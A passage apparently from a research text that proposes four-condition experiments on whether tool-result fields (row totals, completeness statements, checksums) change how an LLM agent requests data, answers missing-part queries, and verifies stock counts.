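The four-condition design would suit each untested field. To test a count, a researcher could give the agent 30 rows of parts that need reordering, from a list of either 30 or 128, and either show or hide the total. The researcher would score whether the agent requests the remaining rows and whether it makes needless requests when it already has them all.

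To test whether an agent uses a statement about completeness, an experiment could have it search for part M8-0990 and find nothing. In half of the runs the stock table would cover every warehouse, and in the other half Hull's data would be missing. When shown the completeness statement, the agent should answer "no" in the first case and "unknown" in the second. An agent that answers "unknown" in both cases has become more cautious without using the statement.

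Testing a checksum field requires a different kind of faulty result, because software can block data that fails the check, so the model would normally see only data that passes. The risk is that "checksum valid" makes an agent trust a number that was already wrong when the checksum was computed. A researcher could test this by giving agents correct and incorrect stock counts, all with valid checksums, and showing the check's result in half of the runs. If agents verified the incorrect counts less often in those runs, the field would be harmful.
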